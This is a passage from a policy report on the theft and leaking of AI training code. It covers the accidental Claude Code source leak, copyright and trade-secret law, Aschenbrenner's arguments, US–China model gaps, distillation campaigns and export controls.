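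A seller could demonstrate a training technique in a similar way, by training two small models, one with the technique and one without, and letting the buyer compare their losses. But small tests can mislead, as explained earlier, and a full-sized one would cost millions of dollars. The buyer would have to rely on the seller's word that a leading developer had tried the technique at scale and kept it. That claim would be credible from an engineer at the company, but not from a hacker who had copied 450 folders in a rush.

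So an insider selling to a regular customer would probably get a much higher price than a gang selling on a forum. The sale would also be harder to discover because it would not be advertised.

### Chips have to cross a border

AI chip smugglers can prove what they are selling, but delivering it is difficult. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips without the required licences between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be between 5,300 and 6,400 chips. TeamPCP asked $25,000 for the whole Mistral archive, about the price of one chip.

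Hsu and his associates needed suppliers, warehouses and shipping companies. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Investigators traced more than $50 million of the scheme's funding to China. In a related part of the case, prosecutors say workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Every step produced a document or a witness. The authorities could still seize chips that had not left the country, and they took more than $50 million in chips and cash.

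An ordinary home internet connection could send Mistral's 5 gigabytes abroad in about seven minutes without a customs declaration, whereas a server with eight H100s can weigh 130 kilograms and has to be physically shipped. The sender would also still have the original and could sell it again, while a smuggler can sell each chip only once.

Code theft leaves some traces. A company's servers may record who copied a repository, as Google's did with Ding, and investigators can sometimes follow a cryptocurrency payment. But the victim has to notice the theft and keep the records, and by then the thief already has the code. By contrast, customs officers can inspect a physical shipment whether or not anyone has reported a crime.

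No state is publicly known to have bought stolen AI training code or other algorithmic secrets. The i-Soon files show that Chinese agencies do buy stolen information from contractors, and the Williams case shows that a Russian broker will pay well for stolen code if it works. A purchase of AI code would be easy to miss, because a state-linked buyer could have paid TeamPCP's $25,000 through an intermediary without Mistral or the sellers knowing who ended up with the files.

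## The accidental release of Claude Code's source

About six weeks before TeamPCP offered Mistral's repositories for sale, Anthropic accidentally published source code for one of its most valuable programs, Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software on a user's computer. An update on 31 March 2026 exposed around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026).

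The source was product code of a kind programmers call a harness, which connects a finished model to files and tools and instructs it how to use them. Readers could learn from it how Anthropic puts a model to work, but the release included no model weights, and nobody has reported finding training code that would show how Anthropic makes its models.

### How the code got out

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of packages written in JavaScript and related languages. Before a release, a build program turns the source into a compact form that computers can run but people can barely read. A source map is a debugging file that links the compact version to the original. Version 2.1.88 included a 59.8-megabyte source map. The map pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source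 code* (2026).

Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found the leak and posted the news on X. Capoot's *Anthropic leaks part of Claude Code's internal source code* reports that the post went up at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time and had more than 21 million views. By early the next day it had more than 29 million, according to a Guardian report summarised in HKU's *Claude's code* (2026).

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that the release process had a few manual steps and the team had made a mistake in one of them. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* quotes him as saying that nobody was fired and that the solution was more automation, with Claude checking the results. Roy Paz of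 the security firm LayerX suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the usual safeguards, which Anthropic denied. An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

Readers of the code found dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not released. One kept the agent working in the background while the user was idle, and another had it review past sessions and apply the lessons to later ones. In China, where Anthropic's services are unavailable, developers rushed to download copies and study the agent's design and memory, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Claw Times. A systems architect in Beijing told the newspaper that the code was "a treasure" for AI companies.

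Two days after the leak, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Dario Amodei about it, describing Claude as critical to national security operations and warning that the United States would lose its edge if someone replicated it, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). But nobody could replicate Claude from its harness. A rival could use the code to build a better coding agent around a model it already had, which is a smaller gain. Some of that knowledge was already available, since outside developers had partly reverse-engineered Claude Code and OpenAI deliberately publishes parts of its own comparable software, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*. The unreleased features were probably more useful to competitors.

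### Takedowns and rewrites

Within hours, people had copied the source to GitHub and others had made forks, or linked copies, of those repositories. Anthropic demanded the removal of copies under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners demand that websites remove infringing copies without a judge reviewing the demand first. A website that complies promptly avoids liability for what its users posted.

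By the morning of 1 April, Anthropic had forced more than 8,000 copies and adaptations off GitHub, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent*. Most of those removals were a mistake. GitHub had disabled a network of about 8,100 linked repositories, many of them legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reported that Anthropic then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks. Cherny said the excess removals were "not intentional", and a colleague blamed a communication mistake, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

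GitHub has a rule meant to prevent this. In GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, the company said it would require copyright owners to investigate and name each fork, because forks can differ a great deal from the original. It has made exceptions for repositories that people are still copying. When GitHub (2025) processed a notice from Anthropic in March 2025, it disabled a whole network for that reason, but the network had only 15 repositories. For comparison, all the DMCA notices GitHub handled in 2025 affected 47,288 repositories, a figure given by Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. (The 8,100 in that title is the number of repositories, not of notices.)

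The total number of copies is unknown. *Inside Claude Code*, a newsletter article, reports that people had forked the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it, far more than the number of forks in the network GitHub disabled. Neither figure includes copies on private computers, which takedown notices can't remove.

Meanwhile Sigrid Jin, a student developer from South Korea, had used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to rewrite the core of the program in Python and published the result as Claw Code before sunrise on the day of the leak. Within a day, 100,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it. Versions in other programming languages followed. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), reported that the programmer said the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown.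 This seems to have worked, since Claw Code was still online when Jenkins wrote about it on 30 April.

### What copyright covers

Copyright protects the text of a program but not the method it carries out. Ball (2026) explains in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* that a programmer may generally study someone else's code, work out what it does and write something similar. So Anthropic had a strong claim against people who posted exact copies of its files and a much less certain one against Jin.

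Translating a program into another programming language can still infringe copyright. Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, writes that a translation may count as an unauthorised derivative work if it carries over protected expression, which can include parts of a program's structure as well as its wording. Companies that want to imitate a program safely use a "clean room", in which one team describes what the original does and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. AI lets companies do this cheaply, because one agent can write the description and another the code. A commenter on Slashdot said that the makers of a version in the Rust language had done this. No court has decided whether two AI agents can be separate as two human teams are. Jenkins thinks Claw Code is probably a derivative work, but its makers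 maintain that it contains none of Anthropic's files, and nobody has tested the question in court.

Anthropic faces a further difficulty because American copyright requires a human author and Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code. That percentage comes from press reports and staff remarks. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, cautions that no audited study supports any such figure. Freire expects that Anthropic could still claim copyright in what its engineers contributed by selecting, arranging and revising the code. That claim would be narrower, and it shrinks as the AI's share of the code grows.

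### When a trade secret ends

Unlike copyright, trade-secret law does not require a human author, as Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) notes. It also covers more than copyright does, because the definition in U.S. Code's *18 USC 1839* includes methods and techniques as well as programs, so it can protect the idea behind a piece of code. A company whose models write most of its software therefore has good reason to rely on secrecy rather than copyright.

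But trade-secret protection lasts only while the information is secret and the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, as prosecutors had to prove the owner had done in Ding's case. *The Claude Source Code Leak*, by The Innovation Attorney, says courts have consistently found that owners who accidentally publish information somewhere as open as a software registry have failed to take reasonable measures. Anthropic would struggle to claim as a trade secret anything that millions of people could read in its archive.

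### A ten-line technique

If a company accidentally published ten lines of training code containing a valuable algorithmic secret, such as GRPO before DeepSeek described it, an engineer at a rival could learn the formula from them and write ten new lines for the rival's own system.

The company can send takedown notices to anyone who reposts the original lines, but its copyright claim to those lines may be weak. Courts do not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, and there are only a few ways to write "subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation". The company has no copyright claim against the engineer who took the formula and wrote new code.

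Whether the company has a trade-secret claim depends on how quickly it acted. Under U.S. Code (2021), a person can be liable for using a secret that reached them by "accident or mistake" if, before any "material change" in their position, they knew or had reason to know that it was a trade secret and how it got out. If the company takes the file down after ten minutes, sees from its logs that three people downloaded it, and warns all three, it can argue that the technique is still secret because hardly anyone knows it. The company can sue the rival if the engineer uses the technique after the warning. If the warning arrives after the rival has spent $50 million on a training run that depends on the technique, the rival can answer that it had already changed its position in good faith. If the file stays up overnight and thousands of people read it, the company probably has no trade-secret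 claim against any of them.

Contracts may help the company a little. A reader who had accepted a licence that forbids reverse engineering could be in breach of it. According to Bean Kinney's *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission*, feeding proprietary code to an AI tool may also break a licence or misuse a trade secret, even if the rewritten version infringes no copyright. But someone who never agreed to any terms can't break them. The company could discipline the employee who made the mistake, but that would not recover much of the loss.

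The legal position is different if an insider or a hacker published the lines on purpose. The company could sue that person, and prosecutors could bring the charge on which a jury convicted Linwei Ding, because the theft came before the publication. A rival that knowingly received the technique from the thief while it was still secret could also be liable. People who first found it after it was published would generally be free to use it. Damages might cover part of the company's loss, but no court can make the technique secret again.

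A patent would have protected the method itself, but the company would have had to publish the technique in its application, which defeats the purpose for a developer that wants to keep it secret from rivals. An American patent also does not cover training runs in other countries, which the owner would rarely find out about.

Even where a claim survives, the company must prove that the rival used its technique. Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI tools can restate a secret in a form that "bears no resemblance to the original". If the secret is only ten lines of code, an engineer hardly needs such a tool to rewrite it, and the two versions might share only a formula.

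### Could training code leak the same way?

Claude Code runs on customers' computers, so Anthropic has to release every update to the public and could include the wrong file each time. Developers don't ship training code to customers. They run it on machines they control, so a packaging error of this kind could expose it only if someone had put it in the wrong project.

Days before the source leak, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft blog post about Mythos, a then-unannounced model. Nobody has reported finding a training technique among them. But this accident may be a more relevant warning than the source leak, because a badly configured file store can expose internal research documents, which no software release would contain.

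If a full training codebase got out, its size would give the owner some of the limited control that Anthropic had. No one can memorise half a million lines, so people who want to use the code must keep copies, and the owner can find and remove some of those. AI could also translate the code quickly for different chips, which would lower one of the barriers described earlier. Checking the translation would be much harder than it was for Jin, however, because a developer can test a rewritten coding agent within minutes by connecting it to an existing model, but may not discover a subtle error in a rewritten training system until an expensive run goes wrong.

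The number of copies hardly matters for a short technique, because a rival company needs only one competent reader to learn it. Takedown notices would not stop that reader from using it, and neither would American export rules, which generally exempt published material.

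## Whether stolen training code would help a rival state

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that stolen training code would help a rival state. In June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on how companies might, within a few years, build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as human experts in most fields. He thought American companies' algorithmic secrets could be as useful to China as having 10 to 100 times more compute, and that the companies were about to let China have them.

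### Aschenbrenner's argument

His reasoning has five premises:

1. Better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as more compute does. Aschenbrenner put their contribution at about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 3.2.
2. The leading American companies have stopped publishing their methods, so they will pull years ahead of anyone who relies on public research.
3. They guard those methods badly. Thousands of people know the most important ones, and the companies do hardly any background checks.
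4. A rival that obtained the methods could use them.
5. A lead in AI will decide military power.

He says least about whether a rival could use what it stole. The figure of 10 to 100 comes from the pace of progress and the length of the expected lead. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a lead of t years is worth

advantage = 10^(0.5t)

which is 10 after two years and 100 after four. A lead of seven months would be worth only about 2. Aschenbrenner guessed that American controls on chip exports had made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies, and complained that the United States was leaking algorithmic secrets worth just as much.

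Aschenbrenner also expected companies to run out of good text to train on, after which more chips alone would not produce better models. China would then be stuck unless it obtained the new methods for getting round the shortage. Drawing on the historian Richard Rhodes, he compares this to Enrico Fermi's 1940 measurement showing that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor, which Fermi reluctantly kept secret. A German physicist measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against, so the German project turned to heavy water. In Rhodes's account, Fermi's secrecy helped to ruin the German weapons programme.

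### How far behind China is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and ten months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

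Many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough second measure of how far China is behind. It averaged four months on Epoch AI's general index from January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in computer security, where China's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the larger figure is probably more accurate.

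Single results can give a very different impression. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But CAISI's preliminary assessment placed it behind American models, and The Decoder reported an especially wide gap in writing software exploits, which the assessment measured with a single set of 41 tasks. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3%, based on scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on one benchmark, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). A difference in scores doesn't show how many months one country is ahead, and scores tend to bunch together near the top of a test.

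By late November the lead looked large again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* compared Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65 on another index with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47, and suggested that the gap could reach nine months. That index had recently changed its method. All these comparisons use released models, so they miss any stronger ones that companies keep for themselves.

### Which of his forecasts came true

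Aschenbrenner gave dates for some of his forecasts, and those dates have passed:

| Forecast in June 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Progress would come from new methods such as reinforcement learning | Largely right |
| Within a couple of years, a few American companies would be far ahead of other companies, other countries and open models | Wrong for released models |
| Key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months | China had similar methods within months, but there is no public evidence that it stole them |
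| Chinese espionage would intensify as AGI came closer | Hard to check from public evidence |

Aschenbrenner was right about the importance of reinforcement learning. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate in which post-training's share of the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic rises from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, while pre-training's falls from 67% to 7%. But DeepSeek had published GRPO, one of the central reinforcement learning methods, months before Aschenbrenner's essays appeared.

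The wide lead has not appeared, even though American companies did become more secretive. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Aschenbrenner can answer that he expected a long lead only if the companies protected their secrets, and that he would expect a narrow gap if they had failed. But a narrow gap doesn't prove theft any more than a single strong Chinese model would, because distillation and open publication would also narrow it.

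Aschenbrenner's claim that the companies were badly protected has held up better, judging by the friendly hackers who got into their systems within days. But a poorly guarded secret may still not be stolen. He points out that trading firms keep methods secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation.

### Would China find the techniques anyway?

Stealing a technique saves a rival only the time it would otherwise have spent finding it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of how long that can take. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several other companies released similar models within months. DeepSeek released its reasoning model,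 R1, in January 2025, four months after the first version of o1. Epoch AI guesses that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1.

These figures probably understate how long a secret can last, because they start from the day a product came out. Before then, a thief inside OpenAI could have learned of the method, while outsiders had no reason to look for it. The figures also can't include techniques that are still secret, since no one can measure how long those will take to rediscover.

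Chinese companies have also published important advances of their own. Besides GRPO, these include Moonshot's work on adapting the Muon optimizer to large models and DeepSeek's **multi-head latent attention (MLA)**. As a transformer generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and in a long conversation these fill much of a chip's memory. MLA stores a compressed version instead and computes what it needs from that. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its V2 model reported that this stored data took up 93% less memory than in its previous model. DeepSeek also splits its networks into many small "experts" and uses only a few for each token, so R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

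This record weakens the case that China needs to steal training code, but it also shows that Chinese engineers could understand and apply what they stole. They might still lack the most valuable secrets. Epoch AI observes that the companies with the most compute produced modern language models, the formulas for scaling them and the first reasoning models, and it doubts that companies with less compute will innovate faster.

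Suppose that a rival would discover a technique by itself in nine months, and that its engineers need three months to get a stolen version working. Then

time gained = 9 − 3 = 6 months

If the rival spends $1 billion a year on compute and the technique has a multiplier of 1.1, the $500 million it spends over those six months does work that would otherwise have cost $550 million. The theft is worth $50 million, plus whatever the rival would have spent on finding the technique. If rediscovery takes only four months, as it did with o1, the rival gains one month, worth about $8 million. If the technique would take longer to absorb than to rediscover, stealing it saves no time.

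This assumes that the thief gets the technique as soon as its owner finds it. Each month of delay shortens the gain by a month. An intruder who stayed undetected, as UNC6508 did for two years, could do much better by taking each new technique as it appeared. The rival would then be three months behind on every technique instead of nine. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, those six months would be equivalent to having about 1.8 times as much compute (10^0.25).

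A gain equivalent to nearly doubling a company's compute would be large, since few companies can achieve that by any other means, but it is well short of a tenfold increase. Theft would be worth that much only if Chinese companies took two years longer to discover the techniques themselves than to absorb stolen ones, and nothing in the public record suggests that they are usually that slow.

### What does not travel with the code

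In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down. They interviewed American weapons designers and studied how the bomb spread. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and closely copied the design, but it did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American project, did not test one until 1952.

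Spying saved the Soviet Union time in building an atomic bomb, though it still had to do the engineering itself. The historian David Holloway estimated that without espionage it would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made a related argument about modern weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships. China has found it much harder to match America's stealth fighters, despite extensive hacking. Gilli and Gilli argue that this is because weapons have become so complex that a copier needs nearly the same industrial base and experience as the inventor. For example, a factory needs more than blueprints to make jet-engine blades that last.

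AI code is easier to copy than a bomb or a jet engine. A thief can run it, change a line and measure the result, without needing plutonium or special alloys. China already has many engineers who do this work. The hardest knowledge to steal would be about the largest training runs: which early warning signs matter, what to do when the loss suddenly rises, and which surprising settings have a good reason behind them. But leading Chinese companies have done large training runs themselves, so they already have much of this experience.

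An experienced recruit could supply some of the rest. According to Qian, Moonshot's founder and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States. They are exceptions. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. DeepSeek also has fewer people to spare for studying someone else's code, since it had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

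Stolen code written for one kind of chip would also take time to adapt to another. Google trains models on its own TPUs, and most other developers write for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA software. China is trying to move to Huawei's Ascend chips, which use different software called CANN. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is converting its programs from CUDA to CANN. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at a competitive speed.

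A stolen program that gets the last few per cent of speed out of an Nvidia chip will lose much of its value as Chinese companies change hardware. The formula for GRPO is the same on any chip, so the change will not reduce its value. This is another reason a short technique can be more useful to a thief than the much longer program around it.

### Would a country short of chips gain more or less?

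A compute multiplier is especially useful to a company that can't buy more chips. Suppose a Chinese developer with 100,000 chips steals a technique with a multiplier of 1.1. Its chips can now do the work of 110,000. An American developer could order the extra 10,000 chips instead. The smuggling scheme to which Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty involved about 6,000 chips and many accomplices, so even a modest technique could be worth more than a large smuggling operation.

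Stolen knowledge could also replace experiments. Epoch AI found that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies whose combined compute budget in 2025 was less than a tenth of Anthropic's, used more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A list of which ideas had worked at full scale and which had failed would let such a company use more of its chips to train its best model.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, offers a counterargument. It examines an earlier estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed modern techniques from small models to measure what each contributed, and could explain less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other published techniques contributed less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain came from switching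 from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute, so progress for small models was much slower than the earlier estimate implied.

Their result qualifies Aschenbrenner's claim that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, because that rate applies only to those who train at the largest scale. If current secrets, like the transformer, help more at larger scale, a country short of chips will gain less from them than their owners do. The multiplier of the hypothetical technique described earlier rises from 1.1 to 4 as a training run becomes 100,000 times larger. If it rises by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in compute, a rival with a tenth of the compute used in the largest run would get a multiplier of about 3.1 instead of 4.

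That is still a great deal, and not every technique helps more as models grow. Muon's advantage seems to shrink with scale, so a secret like that would help the smaller company more. Outsiders can't tell whether the techniques that companies now keep secret more often gain or lose value with scale.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap in compute, partly because everyone can copy from everyone else, and a technique that both sides adopt leaves the gap unchanged. This is a good objection to relying on public research, but it applies less to theft, because the victim already has the technique. If an American company has ten times the compute of its rival and a secret technique that has the same effect as doubling its compute, its total advantage is twentyfold. A successful theft would reduce that to tenfold. The rival would still be far behind, and would need several months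 for a new training run before it had a better model.

### Distillation as another route

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a developer benefit from American research without stealing any code. American companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but their terms forbid customers from using the answers to build a competitor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also don't offer their services in China, so Chinese developers need intermediaries to use them.

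In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese firms of mass distillation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI). The agencies described a grey market of "transfer stations", businesses that pass requests on to American models and hide who sent them. They also said that teams of developers had shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. They concluded that distillation was "the critical core" of these companies' development and "not a supplement" to it.

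Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges used to copy its models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million between April and June. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

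These figures are good evidence that distillation is common, but they don't measure how much it contributes to a finished model. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of Chinese development. Some of their details also look wrong. They wrote that DeepSeek had used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 the next month, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but two of the listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies gave.

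They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in mid-July, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the final weeks of K3's training. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to architectural changes and denies that distillation was responsible.

Toner, who testified five months before the advisory, was more cautious. She saw strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. A developer can use distillation to skip or shorten certain stages of training, chiefly by generating training data, but can't use it to reproduce a whole model.

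Estimates of the benefit fall between these views. Epoch AI thinks that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Distillation also needs little data, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. However, the size of the student model limits what it can learn. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

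The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute would by itself imply a 13-month lead, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). If that is right, distillation already gives Chinese companies roughly as much as the thief in the example above would gain by stealing every new technique for years, with much less risk.

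Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by The Business Times. Moonshot, finding it harder to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, had begun to distil Google's and Meta's. But the same report says Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if a new American rule cuts off the computing power it rents abroad. If these anonymous sources are right, losing compute would hurt Moonshot, at least, more than the limits on distillation have.

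Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation affect post-training and the smaller releases between flagship models, while limits on compute affect the large pre-training runs. Stolen training code could help with both stages, and would remain useful even if the victim cut off all access to its models. Distillation needs a steady supply of new answers from those models, and it reveals what a model can do but very little about how its developers trained it.

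China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusations, calling them a "deliberate attack" on the development of the country's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokesperson credited that development to self-reliance and scientific strength, CNN reported. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

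American officials have not accused the Chinese government of ordering the campaigns. The advisory says only that they took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out this cautious wording. A company is not a state-linked actor just because a government knows what it is doing.

### Commercial loss

People who call the theft of training code a national-security problem may mean any of three harms, and the evidence for each is different. The simplest is that a company loses money when a rival gets its research for free.

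Chinese developers compete on price. Axios reported that Kimi K3, when it came out, placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general ranking and cost 40% less. Osmonbekov (2026) described Anthropic's complaint against Alibaba as an allegation that Alibaba had found a cheaper way to catch up. This matters to investors because a leading AI company's value depends on how long it keeps its advantage.

Low prices have other causes too. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence describes a brutal price war in China and thinks the country's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, according to The Business Times. Nobody has published an estimate of the sales an American company lost because of stolen training code. The restitution Ding owes Google can't be used to estimate those losses, because he did not take training code.

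Commercial loss also doesn't necessarily threaten national security. It does if it leaves American companies with too little money for research, or if other countries come to depend on a rival's cheap models.

### Faster military AI

CNAS (2026), a think tank that works on American defence policy, warns that American progress could strengthen China's national security apparatus. There is some direct evidence for this, as a Jamestown Foundation study of Chinese research found that Chinese organisations were using or proposing to use distilled models for surveillance, military tasks and cyber operations.

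That evidence is about distillation, and some of it is about proposals. An army that wants a model for planning or surveillance can also download an open one, so stolen training code would help only if it led to a better model than those already available. No public source links a Chinese military system to stolen AI training code.

A lead of a few months might matter most in cybersecurity, because a country with a stronger model can find flaws in other countries' software before they find and repair them. Chinese models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be part of the reason. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves less for a distiller to copy. Training methods would not have this limitation, because a developer can apply them to any skill it chooses.

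Aschenbrenner goes much further. He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to be "utterly decisive in international military competition", so that even a few months' lead could decide who wins. One objection is that armies take years to buy equipment, test it and change how they fight, as Gilli and Gilli's work on copying weapons would suggest, so a lead of seven months might make little difference. The reply is that an AI able to do research by itself could shorten those years. No country has such an AI, so experience can't yet settle the disagreement.

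### Less time for safety work

A lead also gives the country that holds it time to be careful. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one or two years would let an American project spend perhaps an extra six months making sure that a very powerful AI was safe. With a lead of only one or two months, he thought, both sides would rush. Dario Amodei similarly argues, in an essay that Qian quotes, that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries.

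The concern became more pressing as AI took over more AI research. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to help make it possible to control the pace of automated AI research. If AI greatly speeds up that research, new dangers may appear before anyone has prepared a defence. Fist and colleagues consider these risks plausible but hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

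A secret 10% gain puts its owner only about five weeks ahead, as calculated earlier, so a thief would need six or seven such gains to close the average gap between Chinese and American models. One discovery in a stolen chat message would therefore not end the American lead, but a full training codebase might contain enough techniques to remove much of it. Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing its chip controls and stopping distillation, both of which would benefit Anthropic commercially.

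Even a long lead helps safety only if someone uses it for that purpose. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse for not slowing down.

An undetected theft would be especially dangerous here. If American companies believed they were seven months ahead and paused for five, they could find that a rival had used their own methods to overtake them. Unfounded suspicion can also do harm, because a government that believes its secrets have been stolen may decide it has no time to pause.

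## Export controls on source code and algorithms

Export controls limit what people may send out of a country. American controls cover software and knowledge as well as goods, so they could apply to training code. In practice they do not restrict most of it, and a company may lawfully send an unpublished training technique to most other companies abroad. Stricter rules would not stop thieves, because they would restrict only people who obey them.

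### How the law classifies code

Most Western governments base their control lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and "dual-use" goods (civilian goods with military uses) to control. In 2026 Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, analysed how these lists apply to AI. Algorithms, training data and models can count as either software or technology.

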